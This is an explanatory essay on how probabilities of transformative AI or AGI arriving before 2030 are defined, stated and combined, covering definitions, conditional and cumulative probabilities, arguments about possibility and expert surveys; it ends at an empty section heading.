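# Is transformative AI likely before 2030? How timeline probabilities are estimated, stated and combined

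## What would count as transformative AI before 2030?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has had an effect that large yet. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about when human-level machines will arrive since at least 2009, and prediction websites, think tanks and AI companies have since added their own forecasts. These forecasts are usually timelines, which are probability distributions over the year in which a defined AI event happens. The year 2030 comes up often in them, and is about three years away as of December 2026. A probability for that year is hard to use without knowing which event it refers to, and forecasters have at least four names for the event, with different definitions.

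### Four names for the event

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

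- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- A technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to drive the transition by itself.

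Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he conceded that neither strictly implies the other. The difference matters for a deadline as close as 2030. The rough definition is about an effect on the world, while the clause about jobs is about an ability. A system that could do half of the world's paid work, but that nobody had deployed, would satisfy the clause about jobs and not yet meet the rough definition. Karnofsky's later *AI Timelines* uses the term for AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which also describes an ability and leaves open when anyone uses it.

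Readers also tend to underrate the size of the change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, AI that changed office work as much as the personal computer did would fall well short.

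Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-known term, refers to AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but the details vary between authors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, collected the definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Another definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and a stricter one requires systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Some people use the term without defining it. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so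 too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

Even if Huang's claim is true, it does not follow that society has gone through anything like the industrial revolution. The reverse does not follow either. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the less restrictive term. He thought systems that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify while lacking many human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly observes that the older vocabulary implies that most of the concern belongs with systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

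Surveys have used "high-level machine intelligence" in two senses. In a survey published in 2014 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The research group AI Impacts uses a far stricter definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in its series, defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept that sentence in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

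The same surveys have a second target, full automation of labor, which requires that for any occupation machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues attached the same instruction about feasibility to this question, so neither target requires any worker to lose a job. This contradicts Sarma and colleagues, who describe full automation of labor as a milestone that needs economic deployment as well as capability. The two targets have similar definitions, but respondents date them decades apart.

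None of these events has a precise starting point. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can agree that they were once below it and are now above it without being able to say which step took them into it. For planning, he prefers a threshold of dramatic change in the world, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or could take over from humanity if its aims were bad.

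### From a working system to a changed society

Forecasters can avoid much of the confusion between these terms by saying which stage of the process they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

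A forecast of "AGI before 2030" could be right even if a forecast of "society transformed before 2030" is wrong. For example, a developer could build a system by March 2028 that can do any job a person does at a computer, for less than that person's pay, and start selling it a year later. Hospitals, insurers and ministries would then have to decide who is liable for its mistakes, move their records into a form it can use and rewrite their procedures, which might take most of them until 2032. National statistics on productivity and employment might not change sharply until 2033, five years after the system first worked.

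Real delays have been longer than that. According to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They doubt that AI will take that long, because software can reach users almost at once through the cloud (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and because very capable systems might help with their own deployment. Their doubt is reasonable, but the ChatGPT figure shows only how quickly people can start using a product, and factories were using electric motors long before their output per worker rose.

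Computer scientists usually forecast AI's capabilities, while economists usually forecast its economic effects. As the RAND report notes, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be correct. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August 2026, lists using the same words to forecast very different things as a common error.

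A forecaster might also have in mind the date by which AI's impact is locked in. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within its forecast period, but thought that developments in AI might by then have more or less locked it in, as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. This target is coherent but hard to check, since hardly anybody in 1810 could have confirmed that those effects were guaranteed. The natural reading of the claim that AI transforms society before 2030 is the societal stage, which requires the transition to be visibly under way by the deadline, even if most of it lies ahead.

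### Which deadline?

"Before 2030" means by 31 December 2029. Counting from the end of December 2026, that leaves 36 months, while "by the end of 2030" leaves 48. "By 2030" is ambiguous, because some readers take it to mean the start of the year (36 months) and others the end (48 months). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, met the same problem when it compiled its members' old predictions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) counts a bare "2030" as the middle of that year, which would leave 42 months. A twelve-month difference would hardly matter over several decades, but it is a third of the 36 months left before 2030.

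### How to read a timeline

Probabilities in this field are degrees of belief, because nobody can rerun the 2020s and count how often transformative AI appears. A forecaster who says 15% is reporting how strongly she expects it. Roughly, she would pay up to 15 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* labels its results "subjective probability" for this reason. These beliefs must still follow the rules of probability, and most of what a reader needs to know about timelines comes from applying those rules.

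The table below shows an imaginary forecaster's timeline for transformative AI, made on 31 December 2026. She gives only the cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability that transformative AI has arrived by each date. The other two columns are calculated from these.

| Year | Cumulative probability by 31 December | Probability of arrival in that year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
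| 2028 | 8% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 2029 | 15% | 7% | 7.6% |
| 2030 | 23% | 8% | 9.4% |
| 2031 | 32% | 9% | 11.7% |
| 2032 | 38% | 6% | 8.8% |
| 2033 | 43% | 5% | 8.1% |
| 2034 | 47% | 4% | 7.0% |
| 2035 | 50% | 3% | 5.7% |

The remaining 50% covers all later years, none of which gets more than 3%, together with the possibility that the event never happens.

Her probability for "before 2030" is 15%, the cumulative figure for the end of 2029. Her probability for "by the end of 2030" is 23%, about half as much again, from the same forecast. Subtracting the previous year's cumulative figure gives the probability of arrival within a single year, which for 2029 is 15% minus 8%, or 7%. Published timelines seldom give a figure for every year. Karnofsky gives cumulative probabilities for just three dates (2036, 2060 and 2100), and Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a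 probability, then fitted a smooth curve to them.

The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It is a conditional probability, written P(A | B), which means the probability of A if B is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. For 2029, A is arrival in that year (7%) and B is no arrival by the end of 2028 (100% minus 8%, or 92%), so the hazard rate is 7 divided by 92, or about 7.6%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* uses the same notation for AGI, with conditions such as "no AGI by 2035" after the bar.

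Conditioning also explains why the probability of an event before a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without it. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, and the forecaster learns nothing else that year, her probability for "before 2030" becomes 12 divided by 97, or 12.4%. If 2028 passes the same way, it falls to 7.6%.

An unconditional probability supposes nothing and gives every condition its own weight. Suppose that the forecaster sees a 10% chance of a war or some other disaster that badly disrupts research before 2030. She puts transformative AI before 2030 at 16% without such a disruption and at 6% with it. Her unconditional figure is then

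0.90 × 16% + 0.10 × 6% = 15%,

which agrees with the table. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse when the condition sits in the small print of a questionnaire. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, when they dated high-level machine intelligence, that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. They gave no such instruction for full automation of labor. An answer about high-level machine intelligence is therefore conditional on science going on undisturbed, and someone who quotes it as a plain forecast has dropped the condition.

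People often reduce a timeline to one year, and the median and the mode are two common choices. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2035. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2031, with 9%. The mode is earlier because the distribution has a long right tail, since arrival can come many decades later than expected but only a few years sooner. The forecaster thinks it 68% likely that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2031. An average year would not help, since she allows for the possibility that it never arrives. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers had compared its old modal year with newer median results as if they were the same statistic. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, suspects that most people treat any named year as the date after which they can complain that the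 prediction failed.

A median of 2035 is compatible with any probability of transformative AI before 2030 from zero up to just under 50%. A second forecaster thinks that everything depends on a generation of computer chips due in 2034, so he gives 1% by the end of 2029, 5% by the end of 2033 and 50% by the end of 2035. A third believes that current methods will either succeed very soon or stall, so she gives 40% by the end of 2029 and adds only ten percentage points over the following six years. All three forecasters have a median of 2035, but their probabilities for transformative AI before 2030 are 15%, 1% and 40%.

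## How does the probability that such AI is possible differ from the probability that it arrives by a date?

A person can be nearly certain that transformative AI is possible and still think it very unlikely before 2030. Arguments about the limits of machines often blur this difference, because they run together four claims:

- *Possible in principle.* No law of logic, mathematics or physics rules such a system out.
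- *Achievable with foreseeable means.* People could build it with the methods, computers, data and money that they have or can reasonably expect to have.
- *Ever built.* Somebody does build it, sooner or later.
- *Built by a date.* Somebody builds it by a stated deadline, such as 31 December 2029.

The probability that someone builds such a system by 2029 cannot exceed the probability that someone ever builds it, which cannot exceed the probability that it is possible in principle, since nobody can build what is impossible. The system could eventually be built without foreseeable means, since someone might build it in 2150 with a method that nobody imagines today. But foreseeable means are nearly required for a deadline three years away, because a method that nobody has thought of by December 2026 would have very little time to work.

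### Is it possible at all?

The usual argument for possibility starts from the human brain. Brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so physics permits general intelligence in at least one kind of object. The argument needs a further premise to cover computers, which are a different kind of object. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the full argument in order to reject it. Its premises are that the brain is a finite physical system, that its behavior over time follows physical laws, and that a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as one likes. The last premise is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed as a physical version of an older thesis about what machines can calculate.

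Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have three objections. First, the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Second, simulating a brain would require its equations and its exact starting state, which involves roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles that nobody can measure. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not provide a model that predicts an open environment.

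They are right that the existence of brains does not prove that computers can do what brains do, but a conjecture can be probable without being proven. Their point about measurement also concedes a lot, because they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, only that nobody can obtain the models. Their objection is therefore to building such AI by foreseeable means. Like the simulated brain, a human engineer lives through only one course of events and has no model that predicts the world, and she can still do her job.

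Their own case for impossibility, made at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), rests on a property called non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic process these averages can differ, so the average across cases can be a poor guide to what happens in any one of them. They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. Yet a player who keeps going will almost certainly lose about 5% a round in the long run, because one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9.

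Machine learning fits a model to past data, and the usual guarantees hold only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human conversation and social life keep producing contexts unlike the earlier ones, so no training set can be an adequate sample. They also respond to defenders of neural networks who cite a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them, and it assumes that the function is fixed.

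People also have to act in a changing world with limited experience, and they manage without exact predictions. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) makes this point central to its reply to the book's first edition. Landgrebe and Smith suppose that AGI requires an *emulation* of the human neurocognitive system, which copies how it works in detail. According to Rapaport, most AI researchers would be content with a *simulation*, which gets the same results by any means. For instance, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not a mathematical proof of safety. Rapaport also points out that the book rules out any "known" type of mathematical model, which leaves unknown types open, and that experts the book cites on complex systems describe such systems as algorithmic.

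Rapaport seems to have the stronger argument, but there is still reason to doubt present methods, and that matters for 2030. Landgrebe and Smith support this doubt by criticizing the benchmarks on which AI systems have improved quickly. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, which found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Leaked solutions make scores too high, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. Even if every such benchmark were worthless, that would only remove one reason to think AGI is near. It wouldn't be a reason to think AGI is impossible.

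An older argument does address whether such AI is possible in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made it in 1961, based on a theorem of Kurt Gödel. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his version and argues against it. Any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic contains a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So the system cannot prove the formula, which means the formula is true, and a person who follows this reasoning can see that. Lucas concluded that, for any given machine, a mind can do something the machine cannot. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

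The argument's weak point is its requirement that the system be consistent. A mathematician can see that the formula is true only if she knows that the system never contradicts itself. If the system contained all her methods of proof, she would have to know that her own reasoning is free of contradictions, and mathematicians make mistakes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both worried about such assumptions of human infallibility. Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on transformative AI, because a machine could do most of the world's paid work without recognizing the truth of a formula about its own limits.

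### A proof that learning it is infeasible?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle have it. They deny that anyone can build such a machine in practice by machine learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of what people do in different situations and can freely use any machine learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, within a set length, that picks a human-like behavior more often than random guessing would, by a non-negligible margin. The researchers argue that this task is NP-hard. Roughly, a method that solved every case of it quickly would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer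 scientists think none exists. They infer that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. If they are right, human-like AGI is extremely unlikely before 2030.

Their proof is a reduction. It tries to show that anyone who could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem could also solve one already known to be intractable. In that older problem, someone receives samples of inputs and labels and must decide whether a short program can predict the labels perfectly or whether every short program does about as badly as a coin toss. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The samples in the older problem can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, while Dr. Ingenia only has to learn the distribution of human behavior. That distribution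 is highly structured, since people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method might succeed on data with that structure and fail on arbitrary data.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the same proof to other tasks. If the proof were sound, it would also show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, yet researchers have already trained such programs. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark images from light ones. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and nobody else has proved it either. The theorem therefore leaves the question open, and we need evidence about actual systems to judge what machine learning can reach by 2029.

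None of these arguments gives much reason to put the probability that such AI is possible in principle below about 95%. That figure is a judgment, but its exact value matters little, as the next step shows.

### From possibility to a date

Let *t* be a deadline. If transformative AI arrives by *t*, then it was possible, so "it arrives by *t*" and "it is possible and arrives by *t*" are the same event. The definition of conditional probability then gives

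P(by *t*) = P(possible) × P(by *t* | possible).

The formula is exact and does not require possibility and timing to be independent. It has no term for the case in which such AI is impossible, because the probability of arrival in that case is zero.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that transformative AI is possible. To get her probability that it arrives before 2030, she multiplies 95% by the chance that it arrives by then, assuming it is possible. If that chance is 2%, she gets 1.9%. If it is 12%, she gets 11.4%, and if it is 40%, she gets 38%. She is equally confident in all three cases that such AI is possible. Becoming certain of it would raise the middle figure only from 11.4% to 12%.

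Strong doubts about whether such AI is possible would matter more. A reader who was 90% convinced by Landgrebe and Smith that it is impossible could not consistently give more than a 10% chance to its arrival by any date. If the reader kept the same 12% for timing, assuming such AI is possible, the combined probability would be 10% × 12%, or 1.2%.

It is also a mistake to treat a missed date as evidence of impossibility. In 2020, Elon Musk said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo (2022), in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, announced that this would not happen, "not by 2025, not ever!" The year 2025 has passed without such a system, but this doesn't support the "not ever" prediction, because people who thought AGI was possible but decades away also expected that.

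The formula also works with "ever built" in place of "possible", as long as the second factor changes to match. Suppose the forecaster who gives 95% for "possible" gives 76% for "ever built". Her 11.4% for "before 2030" is then 76% times 15%. The second factor is higher than it was with "possible" because arrival before 2030 is more likely given that somebody eventually builds transformative AI than given only that it is possible. Multiplying 95% by 15% would give 14.25%, which is too high because the 95% is the probability that such AI is possible, while the 15% assumes that it is eventually built.

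### The LEAP panel's answer

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the two factors separately in a 2026 survey, the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Through LEAP, it regularly questions AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May, and the results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

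Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

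The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median probabilities were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| By | Supposing agreement before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

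The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median, although the institute's heading leaves out the condition. In the right-hand column, 50% is halfway between 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. The true median is probably slightly earlier, since the panel's probability per year seems to fall over that period, but the exact year is guesswork. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability of arrival by 2047 is 40%.

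These numbers give only an upper limit of 20% on the probability of AGI, by this definition, before 2030, because the 20% covers the whole period up to 2039.

The 80% also differs from the probability that AGI is possible. A panelist who is certain it is possible could still give 80%, and assign the other 20% to a catastrophe that ends AI research, a system that works but costs ten times as much as people, arrival in 2120, or colleagues not agreeing that the definition has been met. The event could also happen without AGI, if most of the panel wrongly believed that the definition had been met.

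Multiplying the medians also only approximates the median expert's unconditional probability, because the median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second. Suppose three panelists give probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40% for agreement before 2100, and 10%, 50% and 25%, respectively, for agreement by 2039 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 9%, 40% and 10%, with a median of 10%. Measuring this error in the real survey would require the individual answers.

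### How should belief change if nothing arrives?

Each year without transformative AI is slight evidence that it will never come, yet the chance that it comes in the following year may go up. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this combination in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using a problem about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if so it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

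The simplest solution treats the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two more drawers, both locked, which makes ten equally likely places. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain. Four of them are in the desk, so the probability that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 4/6, or 67%, while the probability that it is in the next drawer rises from 1/10 to 1/6. After seven empty drawers, both probabilities are 1/3. In general, if the desk has *n* drawers, the letter is in it with starting probability *L*, and the first *i* drawers are empty, the probability that the letter is in the desk is *L*(*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *iL*), and the probability that it is in the next drawer is *L*/(*n* − *iL*). Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions.

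Few people get this right unaided. Of 61 students, only 12 saw that long-term hope falls while short-term hope rises, and none of those asked for numbers gave the correct ones. Many insisted that the chance stays at 80% however many drawers are found empty. Another 54 students saw a drawing of the two locked drawers, and 18 of them answered correctly, but none of the 54 could then solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus.

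The essayist gwern applied the drawer problem to AI, with years in place of drawers, in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a thread on the forum LessWrong. He supposed a 90% belief that AI is possible, with its creation equally likely in any year from 2000 to 2100. Those 100 years account for 90% of the probability, so the total is equivalent to 100/0.9, or 111.1 years, of which 11.1 stand for "never". If AI has not arrived by 2050, 50 of the remaining 61.1 years are real ones, so the belief that AI is possible has fallen only to 82%. The chance of arrival in the next ten years has risen from 10/111.1, or 9%, in 2000 to 10/61.1, or about 16%. The belief that AI is possible falls steeply only near the end of the century, to 47% in 2090 and 15% in 2098.

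Follow-up comments in the thread kept the 90% starting belief but tried other assumptions about timing. Two used a bell curve centered on 2050, one with a standard deviation of 10 years and the other 17. Others treated AI as the result of successive breakthroughs, each with a constant chance of arriving at any moment until it does, and an average total wait of 50 years. The table shows the probability that AI is possible if it has not arrived by each year. The thread gives 0.03% for the narrower curve in 2099, but that is the value for 2090, so the table corrects it.

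| No AI by | Even spread | Bell, 10 years | Bell, 17 years | One breakthrough | Five breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 90% | 89% | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 52% | 69% | 61% |
| 2080 | 64% | 1% | 26% | 65% | 47% |
| 2099 | 8% | 0.0004% | 2% | 55% | 22% |

As years pass without transformative AI, the probability that it is possible falls. Up to 2050, assumptions about how it would arrive hardly affect this probability. After that, it falls much faster for a forecaster who was confident that AI would arrive in a particular period, because most of that period has passed. If AI depends on a single breakthrough, there is no such period, and the probability that it is possible is still about 30% in 2150.

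The rise in the chance of arrival within the next ten years also depends on the assumptions. In the one-breakthrough version, that chance falls slightly, from 16% in 2000 to 14% in 2050, because the expected wait never gets shorter and doubt that such AI is possible grows. In the narrower bell-shaped version, it reaches 56% in 2050 and falls back to 16% by 2070. So it is sound to infer that such AI "must be due soon" only if there is a reason to think the remaining time is limited.

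The thread also uses "possible" loosely. With an even spread that ends in 2100, belief falls to zero in that year if AI has not arrived by then, and gwern describes the possibility as disproven. But his 90% is the probability that AI arrives within the century, and AI that first appeared in 2130 would have been possible all along. Readers could make the same mistake with LEAP's "before 2100".

A footnote in one comment describes another mistake, which is using unconditional probabilities where the calculation needs probabilities that assume AI is possible. The comment's wider bell-shaped curve came from a survey in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050, and those answers were apparently unconditional. If the probability that AI is possible is 90%, the correct inputs are 10/90, or 11%, by 2028 and 50/90, or 56%, by 2050. This correction moves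 the center of the curve about two years earlier. It also lowers the probability that AI is possible, given that none has arrived by the end of 2070, from 52% to 43%. The opposite mistake, reading LEAP's conditional date of 2050 as unconditional, makes AGI seem about seven years closer than the panel's answers imply.

Non-arrival is only part of the evidence, of course. Forecasters also see what each year's systems can do, and the hope function leaves that out. One participant in the thread said he would start to take people like Penrose seriously if fifty years passed without human-like AI and with no collapse of civilization to explain it. Three years is a much weaker test. The forecaster who put possibility at 95%, and arrival before 2030 at 12% if it is possible, would revise her belief in possibility at the end of an empty 2029 to

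(0.95 × 0.88) / (1 − 0.114) = 94.4%.

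## What have surveys, panels and individual forecasters estimated for 2030?

The LEAP experts' answers implied at most a 20% chance of AGI before 2030. Other groups' estimates range from about 1% to more than 65%, but almost no two groups were forecasting the same event. Most headline results give only a median year, so the probability for 2029 or 2030 has to come from other points on the same timeline.

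### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues combined their answers into a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues undisturbed. The combined chance of full automation of labor was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

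Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, where the curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 20% in 2031. The probability by the end of 2029 is therefore between 10% and 20%, and linear interpolation between the 10% and 20% points gives about 15%. For full automation of labor, the probability by that date is below 10%.

These figures depend on how the question was phrased. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked half of the respondents how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* version). It asked the other half how many years it will take until the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the *fixed-probabilities* version). A forecaster with a settled timeline would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either version.

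The two halves gave very different forecasts. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence and 20 years for a 50% chance, or 2028 and 2043. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave medians of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, which puts the 50% point in 2063. The implied probability by 2029 is a little over 10% in the fixed-probabilities half and under 10% in the fixed-years half. Adamczewski found the same pattern for single occupations such as retail salesperson, with fixed years again producing later dates.

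Three points do not make a whole timeline, so AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and have a long right tail, with two adjustable parameters. The computer picks the curve that minimizes

Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the respondent's probability at one of the three dates and *p̂*ᵢ is the curve's probability at the same date. AI Impacts then averages all the curves' probabilities year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Respondents never see the curves.

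A curve with two parameters can usually pass through two points but not three. Adamczewski shows that the worst fits match two answers exactly and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens because the formula gives an error of five percentage points the same weight near 50% as near 99%, although the odds change far more near 99%. Bad fits at the 10% end could distort a figure for 2029, but when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer, the combined result hardly changed.

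Using the mean rather than the median makes a larger difference. In the fixed-years half, the mean probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10 years was 18.3%, while the median was 10%. At least 15% of respondents answered 50% or more, which pulled the mean up. For full automation of labor within 10 years, the mean was 6% and the median was zero. So a fairly small group of confident respondents raised the 15% average for 2029, and a typical respondent would have given a lower probability.

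Whether a question asks about tasks or occupations affects the estimates most. The combined date for full automation of labor is 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Yet full automation should be feasible no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of researchers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

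Sarma and colleagues also mention the gap, but they use Müller and Bostrom's older definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers only *most* professions. That makes the gap look reasonable, since machines would master most professions before all of them. With AI Impacts' actual wording, the respondents as a group contradicted themselves, and it isn't clear which set of answers is closer to what they believe.

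AI Impacts conceded in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. Adamczewski found that people have nevertheless reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He suggests combining the two targets and using medians, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. For 2048, the middle half of respondents' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

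The latest survey in the series dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the 50% date had moved to 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and to 2098 for all occupations. The date for high-level machine intelligence had barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2059), then moved 17 years earlier by the 2024 survey.

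A median of 2042 implies a rough probability for 2029 if the 2024 curve has the same shape as the 2023 curve. In 2023, the combined curve reached 10% after 4 years, 20% after 8 and 50% after 24. If the 2024 curve reaches 50% after 18 years instead, it would pass 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, which makes the probability for 2029 about 17%. All 1,580 respondents in that analysis answered before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

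In a much smaller but more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including work unlike anything in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. So between 47% and 66% placed AGI before 2030.

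Those percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If ten researchers each think AGI before 2030 is 60% likely, all ten may answer that they expect it, but the group's probability is still 60%. The definition is also much easier to meet than AI Impacts', since it does not require AI to do every task or to work more cheaply than people. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the respondents (52.4%) thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it exists or is at most five years away, so at least 18% must have held both views.

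### Tournaments, forecasting groups and platforms

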